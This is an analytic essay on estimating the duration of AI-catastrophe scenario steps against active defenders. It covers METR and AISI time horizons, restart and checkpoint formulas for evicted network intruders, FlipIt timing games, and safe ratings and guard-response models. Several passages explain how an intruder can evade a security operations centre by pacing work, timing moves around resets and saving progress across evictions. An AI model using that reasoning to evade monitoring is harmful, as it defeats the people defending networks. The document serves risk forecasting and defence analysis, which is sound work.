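# Estimating task duration against active defenders and adaptive opposition

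## What does it mean to give a scenario step a length in working hours?

Some forecasters of AI catastrophe divide a scenario into steps and estimate how long each step would take a skilled person. They then compare that time with the length of task that AI agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own, using software tools) can complete. They usually measure agents by their time horizon, which is the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. If a step would take a person six hours and the best agents have a time horizon of twelve hours, they treat the step as one AI can probably do.

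The length of a step in hours can mean working time or elapsed time. Working time counts the hours a skilled person spends actively working on the task. Elapsed time is clock or calendar time from start to finish, including waiting. For example, the step might be to keep access to a company's network long enough to copy its data. An intruder who spends 15 minutes a day on the network for three weeks puts in about five hours of working time over roughly 500 hours of elapsed time.

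In security work, a foothold is the attacker's first working access inside a network. A defender is anyone who can detect and hinder a scenario step, such as a monitor, an auditor or the police. In a large company, the defender is usually the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for intrusions and responds to them. Eviction is the removal of an attacker's access after detection, and dwell time is the elapsed time from the start of a compromise to its detection. A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it to test its defences. In an assumed-breach exercise, the red team receives a foothold at the start.

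A step's unopposed work is the working time it takes when nobody reacts to it. Testers can measure this fairly well, and it is almost all that the time-horizon method measures.

### From timed people to a time horizon

The method comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. For the longer tasks, the researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, recorded their screens and paid bonuses for finishing quickly. They set each task's length to the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, or estimated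 it themselves where they had no usable attempts.

Each agent then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes success fall more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, and for the models in the paper it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), and on that curve an agent completes about one in eight tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

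The hours on this scale measure a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its current figures, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also rules out adding up the hours of separate tasks, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This matters for the network step because much of "keeping access" consists of short checks with long waits between them, and their total time is not the length of one hard task.

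The hours also depend on whom the testers time. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. An estimator who asks a company's own administrator how long it would take to find and copy the data will therefore get a much smaller number than one who asks an outsider. The outsider's number belongs on METR's scale.

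METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can set an upper bound on a horizon only with tasks that the agent fails, and few remained. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

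The choice of analysis affects the results more as the supply of tasks runs out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but remained weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations designed by the models useful.

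A tenfold increase in a step's length adds more difficulty for AI at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Being unsure whether a step takes 5 minutes or 25 matters little, but the same fivefold uncertainty around 5 hours changes the estimate of how hard the step is for AI.

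### Human times for hacking tasks

For attacks on computer networks, the closest figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group. Both used METR's method.

AISI's "narrow" suite consists of self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It reports the 80% horizon and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

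The suite cannot measure how wide the margin is, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token cap. By May 2026 the suite had almost no unsolved long tasks left, so its results give only a lower bound on these models' time horizons.

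Lyptus Research grew out of an earlier project by Sean Peters. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five existing benchmarks, with human times from half a second to 25 hours, and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed the human time estimates among that study's weaknesses. For its 2026 report, Lyptus brought in ten professional attackers to calibrate the times of 291 tasks, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a repost of a newsletter by Jack Clark. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the report's main results as a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens per task.

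Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about twelve hours on METR's mostly programming tasks and about three on Lyptus's attack tasks, so a six-hour step is within its horizon only on METR's scale. The token budget changes the horizon nearly as much. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens for the tasks it had failed, though some of that rise may come from the second try.

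The human times in these comparisons are also imprecise. CyBench, one of the benchmarks in the Lyptus study, uses the time the first team took to solve each challenge in a hacking competition. This is elapsed time from the fastest of many teams, which makes it short. But it can understate one expert's working time if several people worked on the challenge together, or overstate it if the team left for an hour to work on another challenge.

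AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training or testing attackers and defenders. These come closer to the step of copying a company's data. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with a foothold, as in an assumed-breach exercise. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. However, no SOC watched the network, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI does not claim to know how the results would carry over to defended systems.

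### The assumption that the task holds still

The formula above gives each task a single t, which works if the task is the same for everyone who attempts it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their environments mostly do not change unless the agent changes them, that no task involves dealing with other autonomous agents, and that very few tasks penalize a single mistake. They limited such penalties partly to save money, since a person who ruins an eight-hour attempt in the seventh hour still has to be paid. The closest the suite comes to including an opponent is five tasks that require code able to withstand an adversary.

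If a SOC is monitoring the network step, a clumsy intruder sets off an alert in the first hour and loses the foothold, while a quiet one works undisturbed. The two face different tasks, so t depends partly on the worker. The timing procedure also breaks down. METR averages only successful attempts, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are. With a defender present, the distortion would be much worse, because the attempts left out of the average are the ones the defender stopped. If ten people tried and eight lost their access, the recorded length would be the average time of the two who went unnoticed.

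METR looked for signs that such conditions matter by scoring its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that make real work harder than test problems. Two of these bear directly on opposition: whether the environment changes even if the agent does nothing, and whether other agents or programs exploit the agent's weak moves. Two more concern the consequences of mistakes: whether a worker is likely to make an irreversible mistake early on, and whether it is hard to return to the starting state. Each additional factor lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length alone would predict. Agents improved at about the same rate on messy and clean tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

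That is mildly reassuring for anyone who extrapolates trends, but it helps little with a defended network. METR added the factors into one score, so the 8 points are an average over factors as different as missing feedback and an active opponent. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Tasks that take people longer are also not always harder for AI. When the researchers scrambled the file names in one search task, the time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. Defensive measures that double a person's time might have a smaller or larger effect on an agent.

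Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about large-scale risk, partly because its tasks have no opponents and don't punish mistakes. That seems too strong for self-contained programming, where the benchmark tracks a real and rapid gain in what agents can finish, but I am closer to his view on the network step.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons on real work are far shorter than the charts suggest. Those data come from ordinary work, where nobody is trying to stop the agent, so they don't show how much a defender would add to a task's length. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of attack alone also leave out the help defenders get from the same AI.

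### Four kinds of opposition

Whether a step keeps a usable length depends on the obstacle it faces. A fixed barrier, such as an encrypted archive, distorts the estimate least, because its strength doesn't change over time or with who is working on it. If the barrier takes four hours and the rest of the step takes six, the step takes ten. Most tasks in AISI's narrow suite are barriers of this kind, and the time-horizon method handles them well.

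A fixed alarm always reacts in the same way. For example, a login page might lock an account after five wrong passwords. The lock penalizes errors, so a careful person slows down and a careless one fails. Testers can still include the rule in a timed task, because it is the same for every participant. The average completion time needs a failure rate beside it, since it includes only the people who avoided the lock.

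When a team responds to an intruder, the same action can have different results. A SOC analyst notices an odd login, disconnects the machine and resets the passwords, and the intruder has to win a new foothold. On another day the analyst is busy with a false alarm and misses the login. The length of the step therefore varies between attempts, and its average depends on the unopposed work, how often the team evicts the intruder, and how much work each eviction destroys. Even without a defender, success falls as tasks get longer, a pattern that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines. A responding team adds another way for long tasks to fail. An agent that works several times faster than a person gives the team less time to react, and a length in human hours does not reflect that advantage.

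An opponent that learns changes the task for later attempts too. After a bank's fraud investigators catch one forged invoice, they can change the checks that every later invoice must pass. A time measured on the first attempt is then out of date by the second. Timing more people would not help, because each attempt would teach the investigators something and so change the task for the next person.

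## Why does a step lose its fixed length once someone opposes it?

Suppose an intruder needs 40 hours on a company's network to find and copy its data. The company's SOC may evict the intruder at any moment, which wipes out all progress. The unopposed work, w, is 40 hours, but the step's duration also depends on two other numbers. The detection rate, λ, is the chance per hour that the SOC finds and evicts the intruder. The reset time, r, is the working time the intruder needs to get back to the starting point after an eviction, for instance by gaining a new foothold. For simplicity, assume the intruder works around the clock, so working time and elapsed time are the same.

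### Starting again after each eviction

If the detection rate λ is constant, an attempt lasts the full w hours with probability e^(−λw). At λ = 0.025 per hour, or one eviction every 40 hours on average, an attempt at the 40-hour step succeeds 37% of the time. At λ = 0.1 per hour, or one eviction every 10 hours on average, it succeeds 1.8% of the time.

The expected total time, including the failed attempts, comes from research on long computations. A program that has not saved its results must start from the beginning after a crash, and the intruder is in the same position after an eviction. Robert, Vivien and Zaidouni, in *On the complexity of scheduling checkpoints for computational workflows*, derive the total with a short argument. Either the attempt succeeds and takes w hours, or it fails. After a failure the worker has lost some hours, pays the reset cost and faces the same expected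 total, E, as at the start:

E = e^(−λw) · w + (1 − e^(−λw)) · (L + r + E)

Here L is the average length of a failed attempt, which works out at 1/λ − w/(e^(λw) − 1). Solving for E gives the restart formula:

E = (1/λ + r)(e^(λw) − 1)

The factor e^(λw) − 1 is the expected number of evictions before the intruder succeeds. With w = 40 and no reset cost, the results are:

| Detection rate λ (per hour) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected evictions | Length of the successful attempt | Expected total time |
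|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.025 | 37% | 1.7 | 40 hours | 69 hours |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 54 | 40 hours | 536 hours |

If the intruder also needs 20 hours to reset after each eviction, the expected total in the bottom row rises to about 1,608 hours, because they reset about 54 times. This assumes the SOC cannot interrupt the reset. Robert and colleagues also allow for recoveries that can fail, and if the 20-hour reset is one of these, the total is about 3,960 hours.

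An estimator cannot measure how much defenders slow short tasks and apply the same multiplier to long ones, because the multiplier grows with the length of the step. At λ = 0.1 and with no reset cost, a 10-hour step takes 1.7 times as long as it would unopposed, a 40-hour step 13 times as long, and an 80-hour step about 370 times as long.

The constant rate is a simplification. Robert and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions describe real computer failures better, but they know of no exact formula for those. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues write in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* that in some of these distributions, failures are most frequent at the beginning. Detection of intruders may also be most frequent then, if they are easiest to notice while they are still exploring. The figures in the table are best read as showing how steeply the total can rise.

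### What the successful attempts leave out

The successful attempt lasts 40 hours in every row of the table, so the three networks look the same in a record of only successful attempts. At λ = 0.1, that record leaves out the time the intruder first spends on about 54 failed attempts, which average nine hours each.

A record of successes can even make a step look shorter when a defender has made it harder. Suppose half of all intruders need 20 hours and the other half need 60, so the average without a defender is 40. Each makes one attempt at λ = 0.05. The fast intruders succeed 37% of the time and the slow ones 5%, so most of the successes are fast and their average length is only 25 hours, more than a third below the average without a defender.

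METR's method relies on successful attempts. For the largest of their task sets, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful human attempts out of about 460. They had good reasons to ignore the rest, since some people lacked the right expertise and the payment scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving to tasks where they expected to earn more. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says it could instead have treated a failure after X hours as a sign that the task takes more than X hours. That would have lengthened the measured times.

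Statisticians call such a failure a censored observation, meaning that they know only that the duration exceeds some value because observation stopped first. Correcting for censoring would remove the bias towards fast intruders in the example above, but it would not provide an estimate of λ. If every intruder needs 40 hours, every evicted attempt ended before hour 40, so the corrected estimate is 40 hours at any detection rate. To estimate λ, testers have to divide the number of evictions by the total hours that all intruders spent on the network.

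### Progress that survives an eviction

Some progress can survive an eviction, such as files already copied out of the network. Suppose the 40 hours of work divide into four ten-hour parts, and each finished part survives. At λ = 0.1, if restarting adds no delay, each part takes an expected (1/0.1)(e − 1), or about 17 hours. The whole step then takes about 69 hours instead of 536. The exact formula for regularly saved work in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) gives the same figure.

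The step also takes 69 hours at λ = 0.025 with nothing saved. In both cases, the intruder can expect one eviction in the time the longest unsaved stretch takes. An estimator therefore needs to know the length of that stretch more than that of the whole step. If the intruder could save progress continuously, the expected total would fall back to 40 hours.

Saving usually takes time. If each of the four saves takes an hour, and an eviction during that hour undoes the part being saved, the total rises from 69 to about 80 hours. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe the trade-off for computer programs, which waste time if they save too often and have more work to redo after a crash if they save too rarely. For a program that crashes every ten hours on average and needs half an hour to save, the best interval between saves is about three hours according to the Young/Daly formula, a standard approximation.

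That formula holds only if saved work stays saved. After evicting an intruder, a SOC can undo their progress, for instance by changing passwords or moving the data, so what the intruder knew about the network may no longer be true. Even if an estimator knows that w is 40 and λ is 0.1, the estimate could be anywhere from 40 to 536 hours, depending on how much of the work survives.

### When the unopposed work is uncertain

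An estimator will rarely know w exactly, and that uncertainty matters more once there is a defender, because w is in the exponent of the restart formula. Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, studied jobs of random length that return to the beginning after each failure. If the job's length has no upper limit, extremely long totals are common enough that the average can be infinite. Whether it is depends on how the chance of a very long job compares with the chance of a very long gap between failures. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) reaches the same conclusion and extends it to jobs with saved progress.

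For example, suppose w follows an exponential distribution with an average of 40 hours, so short steps are common and a few are very long. At λ = 0.0125, the expected total is 80 hours, compared with 52 for a step of exactly 40 hours. At λ = 0.025, the expected total for the fixed step rises to 69 hours, while the total for the exponential one becomes infinite.

This result assumes that the length is unknown but the same for every attempt. Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, consider processes that get a new random length at each start. They calculate the expected total by dividing the average time until an attempt ends, successfully or not, by the chance that it succeeds. With the exponential lengths from the example and no reset cost, the expected total is 40 hours at any constant λ. If the lengths vary even more widely, occasional interruptions reduce the expected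 total because they cut off attempts that would have taken much longer.

An estimator therefore has to judge whether a new attempt changes the difficulty of the step. A new attempt might help an intruder who spent the last one searching the wrong servers. But if the difficulty comes from the network, the intruder faces it again after each eviction, and the infinite average is the better estimate.

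### A defender that learns

With a constant λ, an intruder who can keep trying will eventually succeed. That changes if the defender learns from each attempt. Suppose the k-th attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−k), so the first three attempts have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The chance that every attempt fails is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, which approaches 29%, so the intruder has only about a 71% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts.

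The expected time to success is then infinite, because in 29% of cases the intruder never succeeds. Intruders who do succeed need only about 1.5 attempts on average. A researcher who studied only successful intrusions would therefore find a short and seemingly well-defined length for a step that many intruders never complete.

The expected time can be infinite even when success is certain. If the defender learns more slowly, so that the chances of success on successive attempts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the first k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts are enough for 90% of intruders and 99 attempts for 99%. Every intruder eventually succeeds, but the average number of attempts is infinite. The median doesn't show the difference between the two examples, because half the intruders succeed at the first attempt in both.

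Even a slowly rising detection rate can stop an intruder from ever finishing a step. For jobs whose failure rate rises over time, *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) puts the borderline rate at the natural logarithm of the elapsed time divided by the length of the job. For a 40-hour step, that is about 0.17 per hour after 1,000 hours and 0.23 after 10,000. There is a real chance that the intruder never finishes if the SOC's detection rate stays clearly above that curve, but the intruder eventually will if it stays clearly below.

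Real defenders vary greatly in how much they learn. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) describe a means of attack, such as a newly found software flaw, by two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that it will still work next time if the attacker uses it now, and Persistence is the chance that it will still work next time if the attacker holds it back. Both depend partly on the target's vigilance. If an attacker has only one such flaw, which succeeds half the time it is used and remains usable after half of its failures, the attacker has a two-thirds chance of ever succeeding.

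Axelrod and Iliev's cases range from days to years. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, went undetected for 17 months. When an attack reached 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, the company soon noticed and finished cleaning up within four days. They also describe Chinese espionage that vigilant targets often discovered, but that continued for years because many other targets had not kept their defences up to date. An attempt makes the next one harder only if the defender acts on what it finds.

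A vigilant target can also make an attack take longer without adding any work. In one of their examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, and Persistence is 0.8. An attacker whose Stealth is also 0.8 gains most by striking every year. If Stealth is only 0.1, it does better to wait for a year in which the stakes are at least 3.

### Working faster or slower

The detection rate also depends on how the intruder behaves. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) reports that well-funded attackers tend to advance slowly to reduce the risk of detection. But working slowly also leaves more time for something to go wrong. *Energy-aware checkpointing of divisible tasks with soft or hard deadlines* (2013) models this for computers, where work W at speed σ takes W/σ hours and can fail at any point in that time. If slowing down does not lower λ, it only makes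 success less likely.

If the intruder who spreads five hours of work over about 500 hours faces a detection rate of λ = 0.001 per elapsed hour, the SOC has a 39% chance of ending the attempt before the work is done. A single five-hour session would carry the same risk at λ = 0.1. The slow approach is safer only if working in one session would raise the detection rate more than a hundredfold.

Between those extremes, slowing down can help up to a point and then hurt. Suppose that, for the 40-hour step, merely being on the network contributes 0.01 per hour to λ, and activity contributes another 0.09 at full speed, falling with the square of the pace. An attempt succeeds 1.8% of the time at full speed, as before, about 9% at a third of full speed, and only 1.3% at a tenth. With no reset cost, the expected elapsed time at a third of full speed is about 500 hours, close to the 536 at full speed,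 but the working time falls from 536 hours to about 167. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how pace can change elapsed and working time by very different amounts.

An AI agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish the 40-hour step in four hours. At λ = 0.1, it would succeed in 67% of attempts instead of 1.8%. If working ten times as fast also makes it ten times as easy to detect, λ rises to 1 and the success rate falls back to 1.8%. An estimator therefore also needs to know how the defender reacts to speed.

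### When both sides choose their timing

Defenders also choose when to act. Van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest study this in FlipIt, a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move. The attacker might steal the password, for example, and the defender might reset it. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each tries to control the resource for as much of the time as possible, but loses points for every move.

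Suppose the attacker needs 40 unbroken hours of control, and the defender resets the resource every 60 hours. An attacker who takes control at a random moment has at least 40 hours left only one third of the time. But an attacker who knows when resets happen can take control right after one and always have enough time. If the defender instead resets at random, at a constant rate averaging once every 60 hours, the attacker has a 51% chance of having enough time whenever they move. A regular schedule therefore protects better than a random one only if the attacker doesn't know it.

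van Dijk and colleagues prove a related result for the game itself. When the defender moves at random with a constant rate, an attacker who learns the time of the defender's last move gains nothing by reacting to it, and does best by moving at regular intervals. The constant λ in the restart formula describes a defender of this kind. Against a defender with a schedule, the same average rate can give quite different results, depending on what the attacker knows.

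A defender may also move so often that the attacker gives up. If the defender resets the resource every 30 hours on a fixed schedule, a step that needs 40 uninterrupted hours can never finish, so the attacker has no reason to try. If evictions instead came at random, averaging one every 30 hours, each attempt would have a 26% chance of success, and the expected total would be 84 hours, assuming no time is lost restarting after an eviction. Van Dijk and colleagues find that fast, regular play can force the attacker out, but that it benefits the defender only if the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. If the costs are equal and both sides move at regular intervals, each player controls the resource half the time at equilibrium, and the cost of moving cancels out the gain.

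FlipIt is an imperfect model of a scenario step. It rewards continuing control, whereas an intruder who copies the data once may have no further use for the network. The game also excludes partial control, according to the rules summary in *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a version with insiders, so it cannot represent a half-finished theft. It is also much harder to analyse when both players adapt to each other. *QFlip* (2019) notes that the original work left many questions about adaptive strategies open, and offers a strategy based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error. But it analyses and tests that strategy against opponents whose moves follow fixed patterns, such as regular or random intervals. A real intruder and SOC may both be changing their behaviour, in which case an estimator has no settled strategy from which to work out the time.

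### Would an average over defenders be enough?

An estimator could object that the time an ordinary task takes also depends on who does it. Contractors were far slower than maintainers on the repair jobs that Kwa and colleagues timed, yet the time-horizon method still produces useful results. If one average can cover workers of different skill, perhaps one can also cover defenders of different skill.

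The choice of average makes little difference for ordinary tasks. METR estimates that switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean would raise its average task times by about 25%. The choice matters much more when only some targets are defended. Suppose 100 companies hold the same data. In 99 of them nobody watches the network, so the 40-hour step takes 40 hours. The last has a detection rate of 0.3 per hour, which raises the expected total to about 540,000 hours, or 62 years, even if resetting after each detection takes no time. The geometric mean over all 100 companies is 44 hours, which barely reflects the one company that is almost impossible to rob. The arithmetic mean is about 5,500 hours, which is far from the expected time at any of them.

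Averaging the chance of success works better than averaging the time, at least for one attempt on a random target. If half of all networks are unwatched and the other half have a λ of 0.1, an attempt succeeds 51% of the time. That average doesn't apply to repeated attempts on the same network. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 54%, compared with the 97% that five independent attempts at 51% would give, because an intruder who fails the first time must be on a watched network, where each further attempt has only a 1.8% chance of success.

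Researchers who study AI agents have met a similar problem. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each hour the task would take a human, which gives the same exponential formula as a constant detection rate. Later analyses concluded that this chance falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish whether it does, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve as tasks on which the rate falls.

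Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. For five frontier models in METR's first data release, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, though only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In METR's later release, the result depends on how the human times were obtained. Repeated runs would also help with defenders. Testing many companies once each could not distinguish the half-watched example from a case where every network has the same 51% chance of success. Testing each network twice could, because both attempts would succeed 50% of the time in the half-watched example and 26% of the time in the other case.

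Whether an average is good enough depends on whether the intruder can choose the target. An intruder who would accept any company's data can look for an unwatched network, so the relevant time is close to 40 hours even if most companies are well defended. An intruder who wants one particular AI developer's model has no such choice, so the time depends on that developer's detection rate, regardless of the average across other companies.

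## How have security engineers built the defender's response into time estimates?

Engineers who protect buildings usually estimate separately how long an intruder needs for a break-in and how long the guards take to arrive, then compare the two. The rating label on a safe, for example, gives only the burglar's time, so the owner has to find out how long the guards would take.

### Safe ratings

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, rates safes by how long they withstand an attack. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (UL 687, 2005) sorts combination-locked safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. The letters indicate the kind of attack (TL means tools), and the number is how many minutes the safe must withstand it.

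Those minutes are net working time, meaning the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand. A TL-30 safe passes if they can neither open the door nor cut an opening through it within 30 minutes. Safe and Vault Store adds that UL uses the same tools, and usually the same engineers, for each TL-15 test so that buyers can compare safes.

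No guard interrupts the testers, so the rating describes unopposed work. The rating is also censored, because a TL-30 label means only that these experts needed more than 30 minutes.

Some safe ratings add together the minutes each person works. KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe* describes TL-15 as a 15-man-minute test, which two people could use up in seven and a half minutes. An estimator who reads man-minutes as clock time will therefore overestimate how long a safe delays a gang. For gun safes, which fall under another standard, UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* specifies one technician for five minutes at the lowest level and two for ten minutes at the next.

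Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, notes that UL's best safe ratings are for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The General Services Administration (GSA), which approves containers for the US government, rates them at either zero or ten minutes against forced entry. But a burglar in the field may need an hour or more to open even a zero-minute container, and would attract considerable attention. Blaze concludes that a rating is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real time, because burglars will rarely have conditions as good as those in the test, but may have better tools than were available when the safe was tested.

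The Code of Federal Regulations' *Storage* rule for classified information allows a slower response when a stronger container protects the papers. A US agency can keep Top Secret papers in a GSA-approved container if responders arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm. If the papers are in an open storage area without other layers of security around it, responders must arrive within five minutes. An estimator who took the GSA's ten-minute rating as the time a burglar would actually need would wrongly conclude that a 15-minute response always comes too late.

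An agency can also have an employee inspect the container every two hours instead of installing an alarm. An intruder who knows the schedule then has almost two hours to work, and an inspection that finds nothing may not undo the intruder's progress. Blaze points out that attackers can spread many attacks on a safe's lock over several visits. The 2002 edition of *21 CFR 1301.72* requires safes in which manufacturers and distributors keep controlled drugs to resist lock manipulation for 20 man-hours but forced entry for only ten man-minutes. Which figure matters depends on whether the burglar can come back unnoticed.

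### The last useful alarm

An intruder at a guarded site has to get past several barriers, any of which may set off an alarm. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, describes a way to calculate whether guards will arrive in time. The method was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

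The analyst lists the intruder's tasks in order and estimates how long each takes and how likely it is to set off an alarm. The critical detection point is the last point at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to interrupt the intruder. The analysis produces the probability of interruption, which *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the chance that the guards arrive before the intruder finishes.

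*EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, gives the calculation for a single sensor:

P(A) = P(D) · P(C)

P(I) = P(A) · P(R | A)

P(D) is the chance that the sensor detects the intruder, and P(C) is the chance that the message reaches the guards. Their product, P(A), is the chance of an alarm. P(R | A) is the chance that the guards arrive in time after that alarm. With several sensors, the analyst multiplies P(A) by P(R | A) and by the chance that no earlier alarm got through for each sensor, then adds up the results.

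A Sandia training exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), applies the method to sabotage at a nuclear site. The intruder has eight tasks, which take 320 seconds in total. Guards need an average of 146 seconds to respond, and 97% of alarm messages reach them. The intruder has 164 seconds of work left after the fourth task, which is enough time for an average response, but only 104 seconds left after the fifth. The critical detection point is therefore the end of the fourth task.

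The sensor on the fourth task has an 80% chance of detecting the intruder, so the chance of an alarm is 0.80 × 0.97, or about 78%. The guards then have only 18 seconds to spare on average. With the variation the exercise assumes in both their response time and the intruder's task times, they arrive in time after about 64% of these alarms. Allowing for the small chance of an earlier alarm, the fourth task contributes about 0.48 to the probability of interruption. All the other sensors together contribute about 0.06, for a total of 0.54. The sensor on the last task always detects the intruder, but it contributes nothing because the intruder has already finished.

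The exercise then makes the guards faster and adds two minutes of delay at the target:

| Situation | Intruder's total time | Guards' average response | Work left at the critical detection point | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 320 seconds | 146 seconds | 164 seconds | 0.54 |
| Faster guards | 320 seconds | 90 seconds | 104 seconds | 0.88 |
| Faster guards and more delay at the target | 440 seconds | 90 seconds | 165 seconds | 0.99 |

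The intruder's chance of finishing before the guards arrive falls from 46% in the first row to 12% in the second, although the work takes just as long. The two minutes of delay added in the third row help because they come after the sensors. If they lengthened the first task instead, before its sensor went off, the total would still be 440 seconds but the probability of interruption would stay at 0.88. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* also counts delay only from the first point of detection, and recommends that this delay equal the guards' response time.

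The probability of interruption also depends on where the task ends. For a theft at the same site with the original guards, *Path Analysis* gives a probability of 0.99. The thieves face a stronger barrier and need another 140 seconds to leave, whereas the saboteur is finished once the damage is done. Estimators also have to choose an end point for data theft, since a SOC may still stop the transfer after the intruder has found the files.

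Interruption means only that the guards arrive. To get the chance that they stop the intruder, analysts multiply the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, the chance that the guards win the confrontation. The SOC equivalent of neutralisation would be the chance that an attempted eviction removes all of the intruder's access.

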